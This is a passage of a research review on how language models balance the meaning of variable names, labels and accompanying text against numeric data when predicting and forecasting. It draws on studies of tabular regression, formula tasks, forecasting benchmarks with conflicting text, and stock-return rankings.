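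The weight a model gives its prior should fall as the number of contradicting data points grows, as it did in Ma and colleagues' numeric experiments. If the permanent effect that Kossen and colleagues describe extends to trends, the weight will level off above zero even when the model is told in the prompt that the trend doesn't change. If the S-shaped curve extends to trends, most forecasts from series of intermediate length will be close to either the trend the story suggests or the trend in the data. If a model instead averages the two, as the Bayesian formula does, its forecasts will move smoothly from the story's trend to the data's as points are added.

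If models generally favor recent information, a story should have more influence when it is placed after the numbers than before them, and the last few points should affect the forecast more than they affect a fitted line.

The effect of reasoning is harder to predict. None of these classification studies tested a reasoning model, and the largest model of known size, PaLM-540B, dates from 2022. Writing out the counts brought models closer to the correct weights in the coin-toss experiments, so calculating a slope might reduce the story's influence. But a model that reasons about newspapers could write several sentences on the decline of print before forecasting, and so give the story more weight.

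## Evidence from numeric prediction with and without variable names

Numeric prediction is closer to forecasting than classification is, because the model answers with a number and the meaning comes from the variable names. The prompt lists several rows of a table, each with inputs and a target value, and the model predicts the target for a new row. Researchers can give the variables real, neutral or misleading names without changing the numbers.

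*Learning vs Retrieval* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B with and without real variable names. The models predicted insurance costs, used-car prices and Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programs. Real names such as "mileage" generally led to better predictions than "Feature 1" and "Output", although they made almost no difference for admissions. The gap was large with 10 examples and had closed by 100. Unrelated names that fit the same range of values, such as "married" instead of "smoker", worked no better than anonymous ones.

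In a third version of the prompt, the names were real but the targets in the examples were random. The models' errors grew with the number of random examples, so the models were learning from the targets and not just recognizing the task.

The order of the rows affected the predictions, even though it carries no information in such a table. The average prediction went up when Nafar and colleagues sorted the examples from the lowest target to the highest, and went down when they reversed the order. The models may have been continuing the sequence of targets as if it were a trend.

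### Five models and 20 tables

Ma and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2026, using two open models (DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B) and three proprietary ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash). Their 20 tables came from nine fields, including structural engineering, chemistry and dental anatomy, and had 4 to 30 input columns. Six tables became public only after the models were trained, and another eleven had never been public, so memorized values are unlikely to explain much of the result.

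They measured accuracy with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from always predicting the average target. A perfect model scores 1, predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. The table gives the median R² across the models and tables:

| Examples in the prompt | Anonymous | Real names | Gain from names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.4 | −0.335 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.346 | 0.343 |
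| 10 | 0.311 | 0.547 | 0.236 |
| 25 | 0.582 | 0.745 | 0.163 |
| 50 | 0.762 | 0.849 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.825 | 0.865 | 0.040 |

With variable names but no examples, the models did worse than predicting the average. Once they had a few examples, adding names helped about as much as doubling the number of examples. The models did slightly better with five examples and names than with ten examples and no names, and they did better with 50 examples and names than with 100 without.

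The variable names also account for the models' advantage over conventional statistical methods, which use only the numbers. With five examples and real names, all five models beat the three best conventional methods, but the two groups performed about equally when the names were removed.

### What the names contribute

To find out which information in the names mattered, Ma and colleagues altered the prompts with five examples in three ways:

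| Version | What no longer fits | Gain over anonymous names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct names | Nothing | 0.343 |
| Correct names, rescaled values | The size of the numbers | 0.234 |
| Shuffled names | Which column each name describes | 0.046 |
| Names from another domain | The whole subject | −0.063 |

For the rescaled version, the researchers multiplied or divided each column by its own secret factor between 5 and 31.6. A column called "beam depth in mm" could then contain values no real beam has, but a larger value still meant a deeper beam. The gain from variable names fell by 0.109, to 0.234, measured against anonymous prompts with the same rescaled numbers. The drop is roughly what the models had gained from knowing the usual size of each quantity.

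Shuffling kept all the input names but attached each one to the wrong column. The drop from 0.234 to 0.046 shows that the models mainly used the names to work out what each column does. The prompt still revealed the subject and correctly named the target, and the target's name explains nearly all of the remaining 0.046. Using names from another domain also removed the clue to the subject. Ma and colleagues call a match between the names and the values they describe "semantic grounding", and conclude that names help most when this match exists.

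Misleading names did little harm on average. The figure of −0.063 is a difference between two medians, and a comparison of matched predictions found a loss of only 0.010, which could easily be zero. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models ignored these names, because a wrong name can shift one prediction toward the true value and another away from it.

Telling the models that the names were informative raised the median R² by only 0.014, so they evidently used the names without being told to. In a separate run, Ma and colleagues switched on reasoning, and the models' written reasoning contained more specialist terms when the prompt included the names. DeepSeek-V3.2 used a median of 1.0 specialist terms per answer without names and 13.2 with them, not counting words already in the prompt.

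### Whether the comparison is fair

Comparing correct names with wrong ones is a poor way to measure the benefit of names, because wrong names can themselves make predictions worse. *Beyond Correctness* (Sheem, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed this with TabLLM, an older system that turns table rows into text. On a credit dataset, TabLLM scored 0.066 higher with correct names than with scrambled ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it scored 0.003 lower with correct names than with neutral ones, so the entire gap came from the harm done by scrambling.

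Ma and colleagues avoid this mistake by using anonymous names as their baseline. Sheem and colleagues add that a control should remove only the meaning of the names, but the original anonymous prompts differed in other ways too. They contained bare values where the other prompts had a name, a value and sometimes a unit, and they described the model as an expert in "predicting target values" instead of naming the target.

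Ma and colleagues also tried a standardized layout that is closer to a fair control. Both versions labeled the columns x1, x2 and so on, and both named the target. They differed only in whether a list of definitions described x1 as "input variable 1" or by its real name. The medians were still 0.305 apart.

That figure exaggerates the benefit for a typical table because it is the difference between two medians, which can differ from the median difference. When the researchers compared the two versions for the same table, model and set of examples, the median gain across the tables was 0.089. Ten of the 20 tables gained less than 0.07, and three gained more than 0.3. In the original layout, a paired estimate calculated differently was 0.299, much closer to the headline figure.

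Changing one meaningless label to another can change a model's prediction error. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, changed the names of ten inputs from "X0" through "X9" to "First_Variable" through "Tenth_Variable". GPT-4o-mini's average error changed by 26% to 29% on one artificial dataset and by as much as 82% on another. This evidence comes from only two datasets and an old, small model, but a test of cover stories should still use several neutral wordings. The difference between forecasts under two neutral stories indicates how much of the gap between a neutral and a meaningful story could come from wording alone.

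### Formulas that the examples cannot settle

In a real table, the variable names and the numbers describe the same relationship, so a model could make a good prediction from either. Ma and colleagues separated the two with 25 tasks based on textbook formulas. Each formula has two inputs with different roles, but the inputs were equal in every example, so a model couldn't tell from the numbers which input had which role.

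One task concerned how far a beam bends when it is supported at both ends and loaded in the middle. The deflection is proportional to 1/(width × depth³), so extra depth stiffens the beam much more than extra width. If a beam 100 mm wide and 100 mm deep bends by 1 mm, a 200 by 200 mm beam bends by 0.0625 mm. Swapping width and depth in the formula would change neither result, because the two are equal in each beam. The swap matters when they differ, since a beam 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep bends by 0.125 mm, but one 200 mm wide and 100 mm deep bends by 0.5 mm.

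The relation score measures which assignment of roles a model's predictions follow. For two input values u and v, it is

T = log[ŷ(u, v) / ŷ(v, u)] / log[f(u, v) / f(v, u)],

where ŷ is the model's prediction and f is the formula with its original roles. If the model predicts 0.125 and 0.5 mm for the two unequal beams, both ratios are 0.25 and the score is +1. If it predicts 0.5 and 0.125 mm, the score is −1. Two identical predictions score 0, and predictions of 0.2 and 0.4 mm, which lean the right way but not far enough, score 0.5. Because the score depends on a ratio, it ignores errors that make both predictions too large or too small by the same factor.

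The original variable names described the inputs correctly, the swapped names exchanged those descriptions between inputs, and the neutral names were phrases such as "first geometric dimension". All three prompts described the physical setting but didn't give the formula. For the beam, the median score was 0.95 with the original names, −0.82 with the swapped names and 0.00 with the neutral names.

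In all 25 tasks, the median score was positive with the original names and negative with the exchanged ones. Across 2,500 matched comparisons, exchanging the names moved the score in the expected direction 92.1% of the time and reversed its sign 68.6% of the time. Only two lines of the prompt differed, so these results are strong evidence that the meaning of names can determine a numeric prediction.

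The models' reliance on the names is not evidence of bias, because the examples didn't show the variables' roles and a good forecaster would also have relied on the names. The models differed in how well they used them. With the original or exchanged names, Gemini 3 Flash's predictions were typically within 0.7% of the value the names implied, while DeepSeek-V3.2's were off by 56.2%.

### Examples that contradict the names

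Ma and colleagues then created a conflict in 12 of the tasks. They kept the original names but replaced some of the five examples with ones that had unequal inputs and followed the exchanged roles. The names now resembled a contrary cover story. The table shows the median relation scores for all five models together:

| Contradicting examples out of five | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
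| 0 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.68 |
| 5 | −0.24 | −0.86 |

The models followed the examples most of the way to −1 when the variables had no names, but moved much more slowly when they did. Five contradicting examples with names had about the same effect as 2.4 examples without them.

The prior weight is the increase in score from adding variable names, divided by the distance from the score without names to +1. With five contradicting examples, the score was −0.86 without names and −0.24 with them, so the prior weight was (−0.24 + 0.86)/(1 + 0.86) = 0.33. Averaged over one to five contradicting examples, it was 0.43.

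The prior weight varied widely around this average. It was 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-5.2, 0.29 for Qwen3.5-397B and 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Across tasks, it ranged from 0.17 for a formula about bending and twisting in a shaft to 1.00 for the shear strength of soil. A test of cover stories that used only one model and one topic could therefore find an effect of almost any size.

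A low prior weight doesn't necessarily reflect good judgment. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a low prior weight, but it also responded weakly to contradicting examples when there were no names. With 20 examples that left the roles open, its error was 46%, compared with 17% for Gemini 3 Flash, so it seems to have used both the names and the examples poorly.

Ma and colleagues don't compare the weights with a correct value, but the setup suggests that the high weights were too high. The examples had no noise, so someone who knew the formula could hardly explain even one contradicting example except as a mistake. Even if one row in ten had its inputs swapped by accident, five contradicting examples would outweigh prior odds of up to 59,000 to 1, as with the mislabeled reviews.

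By this standard, the result for soil is a clear case of bias. The median score stayed at +1.00 even when all five examples contradicted the names, whereas it reached −0.97 without names. In a version with 20 examples, Claude Opus 4.5's answers still followed the names when all 20 contradicted them. These answers could be reasonable if the user had mislabeled the examples but not the new row, but nothing in the prompt suggested this.

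### The fitted observer

The longer version also allowed Ma and colleagues to test whether the influence of the names fades as Bayesian updating would predict. They compared the models with an observer that considers two hypotheses, the original roles and the exchanged ones. After k contradicting examples, the observer's probability for the original roles is

p = σ(a − kb), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>).

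Here a is the prior log odds in favor of the original roles, and b is the evidence, also in log odds, from each contradicting example. The observer mixes the two relationships according to this probability, p, which gives a relation score of 2p − 1. Without names, a is zero. Because b is the same with and without names, the names can change only the prior. The researchers fitted a and b to each model on each task.

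For Gemini 3 Flash, the median prior probability of the original roles was 0.92, and the median contradicting example multiplied the odds of the exchanged roles by 1.52. With these two medians, the formula gives the following values:

| Contradicting examples | Score with names | Score without names | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.17 | −0.78 | 0.54 |
| 10 | −0.70 | −0.97 | 0.14 |
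| 20 | −0.99 | −1.00 | 0.002 |

Ma and colleagues tested the observer on new data by fitting it only to prompts with at most five contradicting examples, then using it to predict the prior weights for prompts with 8, 12, 16 and 20. The correlation between predicted and actual weights was 0.997 for Qwen3.5-397B, 0.970 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.914 for GPT-5.2 and 0.870 for Gemini 3 Flash. It was −0.799 for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose scores moved toward the contradicting examples faster than the observer predicted.

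These correlations are less impressive than they look because each rests on only four points, and almost any two falling curves are highly correlated over four points. For example, 8, 4, 2, 1 has a correlation of 0.96 with the straight line 4, 3, 2, 1. The size of the errors is more informative. On individual tasks with names, the observer's predicted relation scores had a root-mean-square error of 0.26 for GPT-5.2 and 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5, on a scale from −1 to +1. Claude's error was larger than the 0.52 for DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that the observer supposedly doesn't describe.

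The observer did better on average than on individual tasks. For the four models other than DeepSeek-V3.2, the average error across tasks was between −0.10 and +0.02, close enough to zero to be due to chance. Some of the large errors on individual tasks occurred because the model's score stayed near +1 through the first five contradicting examples, so the fit couldn't determine how strong the prior was.

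Ma and colleagues also tested goodness of fit using all the data. They simulated 1,000 datasets from the fitted observer, added as much noise as in the real scores, and measured how far each dataset deviated from the observer's curve. The P value is the share of simulated datasets that deviated at least as much as the real one, so a very small value would be evidence against the observer. The test did not reject the observer for any of the models. The P values were 0.63 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.61 for Qwen3.5-397B, 0.46 for GPT-5.2, 0.22 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

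### Why a good fit is not proof

The test can't be very sensitive, because it didn't reject the observer for DeepSeek-V3.2 even though the observer predicted the wrong direction for that model on new data. The other models could also depart from Bayesian updating in ways the test would miss.

Other updating rules can produce the same S-shaped curve, including the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to rotated labels. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar formula. Both formulas let later examples count for less than earlier ones, whereas the observer weights all examples equally.

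The fit also sets the prior to whatever value fits best. A stricter test would measure the prior separately, as Kawada and Kellis (2026) did in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They first recorded how likely a model was to give each possible answer to a problem, then showed it an answer proposed by a tool or a user. A Bayesian would combine the new evidence with the full original odds, but on arithmetic problems the models behaved as if they had raised those odds to a power between 0.20 and 0.65. With a power of 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 count as only 3 to 1. A fitted prior would hide this error because the fitted odds would be 3 to 1.

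The assumption that names change only the prior has a further problem. A reasoner who knows the formula can calculate what each assignment of roles predicts, so a contradicting example should be more informative with names than without them. Ma and colleagues found no clear difference in the evidence per example for the four models that seemed to fit the observer. This agrees with the observer, but it may also mean that the models didn't fully use the formula when they read the contradicting examples.

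Models might also switch between strategies instead of updating a belief. Jang, Park and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 60 problems that required a known scientific or economic formula (*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, 2026). When they added ten solved examples generated with the same formula, the share of answers that relied on the formula alone fell by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the field, and the model more often fitted a pattern to the examples. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.7% in economics but rose from 55.3% to 68.7% in geoscience, where the model had often misapplied the formula.

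Ma and colleagues suggest that this is Bayesian updating, in which the prior matters less as examples accumulate, but that doesn't explain the result in economics. The examples there agreed with the formula, so they should have made a Bayesian more confident in it, and accuracy shouldn't have fallen. Most of the loss also came with the first example, which reduced accuracy to 76.4%, and 20 examples reduced it no further than 10 did. A switch in strategy explains this pattern better, although the evidence for a switch comes from another model's classification of the written reasoning.

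Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, found a similar dip when models predicted the properties of molecules. For the largest GPT and Gemini models, 60 examples gave worse results than none in about half the cases, while 1,000 examples almost always gave better ones. But the researchers told the models to answer immediately when the prompt had no examples and to give an analysis first when it had some, so the examples may not have caused the whole dip.

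Ma and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioral and call for studies of the models' internal workings. Their experiments show that names strongly influence predictions when data are scarce and that contradicting data usually reduce this influence, but they don't establish the rule by which this happens.

### From variable names to trends

The formula tasks test whether a model can use variable names to work out what each input does, not how it continues a series in time. The rows of the tables had no meaningful order, and in the beam task the widths and depths in the test cases lay within the range of the examples. A model could use names well in these tasks and still continue a sales trend badly.

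A cover story also provides less information than a full set of variable names. In a time series, the only input is the step number, and the story names the target. On the 20 tables, naming only the target raised the median R² by 0.063, compared with 0.334 for naming only the inputs. Once the inputs had names, naming the target added 0.009. These figures could understate a story's effect on trend extrapolation, because input names such as the dimensions of a beam often reveal the target, while step numbers never do.

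The design itself would transfer well. A tester could use a series whose first points fit two different continuations, so that only the story favors one of them. For example, a quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 22% a step reaches 730 after ten steps. One that starts the same way but levels off at 100,000 reaches 726, and even slight noise would hide the difference. After 40 steps, the first has reached about 285,000 and the second about 74,000. A story about bacteria in a sealed flask implies leveling off, while one about money at a fixed interest rate doesn't. Later points that follow the curve the story doesn't favor would serve as the contradicting examples. Unlike the examples in the formula tasks, they should include noise, since a single exact value could settle the question for a careful reasoner.

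The main experiments, including all the formula tasks, ran with reasoning switched off. Switching it on made little difference on the tables when the prompt contained five examples. With real names in the prompt, it improved R² for 49 of the 100 model-table pairs. But that test allowed only about 2,000 tokens of reasoning and contained no conflict between names and numbers. A model that reasons about examples that contradict the names could try the formula both ways, find that it fits exactly with the variables' roles swapped, and abandon the names at once. It could also decide that the examples must be wrong.

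Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since the ones in this study. The prior weights of five models from the same period ranged from 0.04 to 0.81, which gives little basis for guessing where a newer model would fall.

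## Evidence from forecasting with conflicting text

Forecasters give models text because past numbers often leave out important information. For example, a cash machine's past withdrawals won't show that the bank plans to close it next week. Studies of such text use time series, so they are more relevant to cover stories than the experiments with variable names. But the text usually does more than name the quantity, and it often includes information about what will happen next.

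### Tasks that need the text

*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) presents 71 forecasting tasks in which the numbers alone are not enough to make a good forecast. Most use real series on subjects such as traffic, electricity and unemployment. In one task, the series is the output of solar panels. The recent numbers show no sign that output will fall to zero, but a forecaster who knows that they measure solar power will expect it to do so at night.

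This looks like a useful effect of a cover story, but the text also includes statistics on past output, which help to time the daily peak. The category of text closest to a cover story, "intemporal information", also mixes descriptions of the quantity with facts such as limits on its values. Other texts describe future events. For a cash machine that was due to close, the researchers set its future withdrawals to zero to match the text.

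The scoring also favors forecasts that take the text into account. It compares the model's whole predictive distribution with the outcome, and a lower score is better. When the text concerns only part of the forecast period, that part gets half the weight. If a cash machine closes for 3 days of a 30-day forecast, errors on those 3 days count as much in total as errors on the other 27.

Llama-3.1-405B had the best average score in the original tests, 0.159, where lower is better. The text had cut its score by 67.1%. Without the text, the language models no longer dominated the methods that use only numbers. In newer tests, *TSFM Meets LLM* (Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) found that asking Qwen3-4B, a small model, to reason first lowered its score from 0.358 to 0.189, about level with the 0.191 that the benchmark's leaderboard gives for GPT-4o. Chronos-2, a forecasting model that sees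 only numbers, scored 0.265.

The texts are true and relevant by design, so a model that always followed the text would do well. The benchmark can therefore show whether a model uses text, but not whether it relies on text too much.

The texts are also unusually precise. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on the same kind of task with 190 real series and text from real sources. Gemini had easily beaten TimesFM-2.5, another numbers-only model, on the tasks from Williams and colleagues. On the real series, TimesFM-2.5 was slightly ahead, with a relative error of 0.645 against Gemini's 0.650. A forecast that repeats the previous seasonal cycle scores 1 on this scale.

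Liu and colleagues also varied how much text Gemini received. Gemini's error was 0.787 when it received only a description of the series, such as the price of gasoline in dollars per gallon. Adding dates and upcoming holidays reduced the error to 0.670, and adding related series and news events reduced it to 0.650. Every version included the description, so the comparison doesn't show how the description affected the error.

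Models tested on real series may also remember the data from training. On Google search trends, Gemini's error rose from 0.514 to 0.594 for periods after June 2024, when its training data ended. TimesFM-2.5's error rose by less than 2%, so some of Gemini's earlier accuracy probably came from recalling the figures or the events behind them.

### A summary that contradicts the series

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely more on text or numbers when the two conflict. They generated series of 16 risk scores between 0 and 1, one minute apart, and asked whether the next score would be above or below 0.5. They also gave the model a written summary, supposedly of the same period, that pointed to the opposite answer from the numbers. A typical summary gave no values and described a risk that started just below the threshold, fell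 at a moderate pace and ended low.

The seven models were small, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and had to choose between A and B without reasoning. Each experiment used 2,000 cases. All the models were very accurate when the prompt contained only the correct source. When the sources conflicted, the four Qwen3 models relied more on the numbers, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B relied more on the text, and Gemma-2-9B was the most balanced. Size made no consistent difference among the Qwen3 models. Llama and Mistral were slightly less accurate with the numbers alone, so they may have followed the text partly because they were worse at interpreting the numbers.

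Neither preference is a mistake in this experiment. The numbers were right in half the cases and the summary in the other half, and nothing in the prompt indicated which. No strategy could average more than 50%. Outside the experiment, leaning towards the numbers may be sensible. If measurements are right 99% of the time and summaries 90%, and the errors are independent, then whenever exactly one of them is right, the odds favor the measurements by

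(0.99 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.01) = 11 to 1.

The order of the sources affected nearly all the models, and the last source generally had more influence. Coming last increased the influence of text much more than that of numbers. This fits the prediction that a cover story will have more influence if it comes after the numbers than before them, although the text here was a summary, not a label.

Carletti and colleagues then tested the models on two sources that covered different periods, where the more recent one was always right. The models followed the more recent source much more consistently, and Gemma did so in either order. But sources covering different periods need not conflict. In one example, a patient's risk is 0.96 at 14:09, while the summary describes it as low from 14:26 to 14:33. The risk may have fallen in between, so a model that treats both sources as accurate will correctly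 predict a low risk at 14:34.

Signs of unreliability had less effect. The researchers either deleted half of the numbers or added a note that the summary came from partly corrupted data, and the intact source was always right. Most models lost more accuracy on this test than on the recency test. But missing values don't make the remaining ones wrong. In one example, four of a machine's eight risk scores are missing and the others are 0.36, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16, while the summary describes the risk as high. The scoring counts "high" as correct, so a model loses credit for answering "low", even though all four remaining scores point to "low".

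An outside forecast misled the models most. In this test, they were given either the numbers or a correct summary, along with a prediction from an "external forecasting tool" that had supposedly analyzed the same observations. The prediction was always wrong. When it came last, the accuracy of the Qwen3 models and Gemma was often near zero, so they followed it almost every time. Llama and Mistral followed it much less often.

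When the model can see the numbers, following the tool is hard to defend. A high-risk series typically ends near 0.9, and the tool predicts at most 0.35. For the tool to be right, the risk would have to drop by at least about 0.55 in a minute, although the random variation from one minute to the next has a standard deviation of only 0.05. But the prediction was the only item in the prompt that gave the exact time in the question, so the models may have looked up that time instead of weighing the evidence.

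These experiments hardly test trend extrapolation. The researchers placed the next score 0.35 to 0.45 away from the threshold of 0.5, while the trend moved the risk by at most 0.05 a minute. The last observed score is therefore almost certainly on the same side of the threshold as the next one, so a model can succeed by checking which side the last score is on.

### Changing only the domain

Carletti and colleagues came closer to testing a cover story in a further check, which kept the task the same but changed what was at risk. The generic version referred to a system's "risk", and the others referred to a patient's "deterioration risk", a machine's "failure risk" and an asset's "financial distress risk". For each model, they measured the absolute change in accuracy from the generic version. They also measured the effect of changing the answer format, by swapping the meanings of A and B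 or listing B first.

The table gives the average change in percentage points. The conflict columns cover the cases where the numbers were right, and the results when the text was right differ by at most one point.

| Model | Numbers only: domain | Numbers only: format | Conflict: domain | Conflict: format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6 | 11 | 13 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
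| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 22 | 7 | 17 |

When the sources conflicted, switching the domain changed accuracy by an average of 5.7 points across the seven models. Switching the answer format, which has nothing to do with risk, changed it by 9.4 points. The 5.7-point figure may overstate the effect of domain because it averages the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction, so chance differences don't cancel out. If each version had its own 1,000 cases and accuracy were around 50%, sampling error alone would produce an average change of nearly 2 points.

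The results with numbers only are the most relevant, because the prompt contains no text that conflicts with the series. The domain had no measurable effect on four of the models, but it changed Llama's accuracy by 9 points and Mistral's by 18. The answer format affected both models even more, so they may be sensitive to prompt changes in general rather than to medicine or finance specifically.

The domain may still have influenced the other models, despite their zeros. A description could lower a model's forecast from 0.90 to 0.70, a large shift, without changing its answer from "high". Averages can also hide a bias toward one answer, because half of the series end high and half end low. Suppose the word "patient" makes a model answer "high" more often. Its accuracy might rise from 80% to 90% on the high series and fall from 80% to 70% on the low ones, leaving the average at 80%.

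The descriptions also give little reason to expect different trends. In all four, a higher score is worse, and neither a patient's risk nor an asset's has an obvious tendency to rise or fall over 16 minutes. None is clearly a contrary story, so even a model with a high prior weight might barely change its forecasts.

### Irrelevant and misleading text

Another way to test a model's reliance on text is to replace the right text with the wrong one. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Numerical Time Series*, did this with 14 datasets from fields such as energy, finance and retail. They swapped about half of the text records for unrelated ones and attached the rest to the wrong times. The four forecasters were specialized systems that the researchers had trained separately on each dataset, not general-purpose chat models. The errors below are again relative to repeating the previous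 seasonal cycle:

| Forecaster | No text | Right text | Wrong text | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoT | 0.949 | 0.908 | 0.941 | 82% |
| GPT4MTS | 1.081 | 0.973 | 1.075 | 95% |
| TESS | 0.965 | 0.954 | 0.957 | 23% |
| TaTS | 0.955 | 0.942 | 0.957 | 120% |

For three of the four, the wrong text removed most or all of the benefit. The fourth, TESS, kept about three-quarters of its small gain, which suggests most of that gain didn't depend on the text's meaning. Only TaTS did worse than it had with no text, and by less than 0.003. Random text has no consistent message, so it is unlikely to push forecasts steadily in one wrong direction. Variable names from an unrelated domain also did little harm on average, perhaps for the same reason.

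Ram and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the text predicts the opposite of what will happen. In their system, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B reads the series and the text and makes a first forecast. Chronos-2 then makes the final numeric forecast, using the first one as an additional input but not reading the text itself. The researchers generated 1,000 series and paired each with a truthful text about its future direction and a misleading text that described the opposite. The mean absolute error was 2.802 with the truthful text and 3.025 with the misleading one, compared with 2.929 for a fine-tuned Chronos-2 without any text.

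The misleading text therefore raised the error by 8% compared with the truthful text. This is the sounder comparison, because the system and the series were the same. The 3% difference between the misleading text and no text also includes any other effects of adding a language model to the system.

Since Chronos-2 can discount the first forecast, the final error may understate how much the text affected the language model. In a separate test of the language model's own forecasts, misleading text raised the error by 7.9% and text from other datasets raised it by 5.0%, while rephrasing the correct text changed it by 0.3%. Much of the harm from misleading text may therefore come from losing useful information rather than from following a false prediction.

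The researchers' forecasting prompt also told the language model to look for "forward-looking statements, expectations, or indicators of future change", so a model that forecasts a fall because the text predicts one is following instructions. Its repeated forecasts may also agree closely when the text is unhelpful, and on real series the system did particularly badly when this happened. Consistent forecasts are therefore not evidence that a model was unaffected by misleading text.

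### From claims to labels

Most of the texts in these studies contain claims about a series' past or future course, rather than labels saying what the series measures. How far a model should follow such a claim depends mainly on how reliable the source is. A model's response to claims need not predict its response to labels. It could follow every written summary and still be unaffected by the word "print" in a description of newspaper subscribers, or disregard an outside forecast and still predict that print subscriptions will fall because of the label.

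With some changes, the risk series could properly test the effect of cover stories. The tester would remove the summary and choose labels that raise different expectations. With daily readings, "risk of failure since the last service" suggests a rise, and "risk of complications since surgery" suggests a fall. The tester should also ask about a value further in the future. If the risk starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.02 a day, it is 0.65 at the sixteenth reading and, if the trend continues, 0.41 twelve days later. A model that copies the last reading would answer "high", while one that continues the trend would answer "low". Asking for the number itself would also reveal smaller shifts.

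## Evidence from financial and economic forecasts

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that kept a set of numbers the same and changed what the prompt called them. The new label made almost no difference. How much we can infer about cover stories from this result depends on how the model used the numbers under their true label.

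### Ranking stocks by last week's return

A stock's return is the percentage change in its value over a period. A steadily rising price produces a run of positive returns, so expecting recent returns to repeat means expecting the price trend to continue.

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the weekly returns of ten unnamed stocks over 12 weeks and asked it to rank the stocks by their return in the following week. They repeated this for 1,283 contests that people had entered on a website called Forcerank in 2016 and 2017. They then fitted the regression

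rank<sub>t+1</sub> = γ + β<sub>0</sub>·return<sub>t</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>·return<sub>t−1</sub> + … + β<sub>11</sub>·return<sub>t−11</sub> + error,

where a rank of 10 is the best. A positive β means that stocks with high returns in that week received better ranks. The same regression with people's ranks, and with the returns that actually followed, gives two comparisons:

| Week of the past return | GPT-4o's rank | People's rank | Actual next return |
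|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 38.84 | 12.62 | 1.15 (not significant) |
| One week earlier | 2.94 | 2.31 | −3.06 |
| Two weeks earlier | 1.92 | 2.18 | −3.90 |
| Three weeks earlier | 0.87 (not significant) | 2.58 | −2.80 |

The 38.84 means a return 10 percentage points higher in the latest week moved a stock up 3.9 places. Weekly returns tend to reverse, but in this sample the reversal came from the three weeks before the latest one. The latest week's return had no detectable relation to the next week's return, yet GPT-4o relied on it most. All 12 past returns together explained only about 1% of the variation in actual returns, so they were of little use for prediction.

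These coefficients don't show how strongly GPT-4o extrapolated past returns, because it had to rank the stocks even if its forecasts for them were almost equal. A model that forecasts that each stock will repeat a hundredth of last week's return produces the same ranking as one that forecasts that the whole return will repeat. When Chen and colleagues used past ranks instead of past returns, the latest week's rank had a coefficient of 0.91 and past ranks explained 84% of the variation, so GPT-4o came close to copying last week's order.

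Numeric forecasts are more informative. Gao and colleagues asked a model to forecast monthly returns for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. A return one percentage point higher in the latest month raised the forecast by 0.394 points, a strong tendency to extrapolate. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found the same tendency in AI trading agents, with a coefficient of 0.121 for the current period's return and 0.608 for the return over the next ten periods. But all these prompts concerned financial returns, so the results don't show how much the financial description contributed.

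### The same numbers called cash flows

In the relabeling test, Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o that the weekly returns were quarterly changes in companies' cash flow and asked it to rank the companies by cash flow in the next quarter. The coefficient for the latest period was 39.49, compared with 38.84 under the true label. Even if the two estimates are treated as independent, a 95% interval for the difference is about −2.2 to 3.5, so the label probably changed the coefficient by less than 10%. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Green, describes this as "a generic tendency to extrapolate".

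The result is evidence against a large effect of the cover story, but only for two similar stories. Both labels described company performance, and both prompts called the companies "stocks". If GPT-4o predicts similar behavior for cash flows and returns, swapping the labels will change its forecasts little, even if those forecasts depend heavily on the label. Chen and colleagues did not measure what the model predicts for either quantity without the data. The ranking could also hide an effect, because the order would stay the same if the cash-flow label halved the predicted continuation for every stock.

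Two other results fit a general tendency. Adding company facts such as earnings, debt and trading volume left the latest week's coefficient between 36.2 and 37.5, although the coefficient for the week before roughly doubled. GPT-4o also responded about equally to gains and losses in the latest week (coefficients of 41.11 and 36.07), whereas people responded much more to losses (16.71) than to gains (9.50). A model that had simply learned to imitate investors should have shown the same imbalance.

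### Price charts and optimistic forecasts

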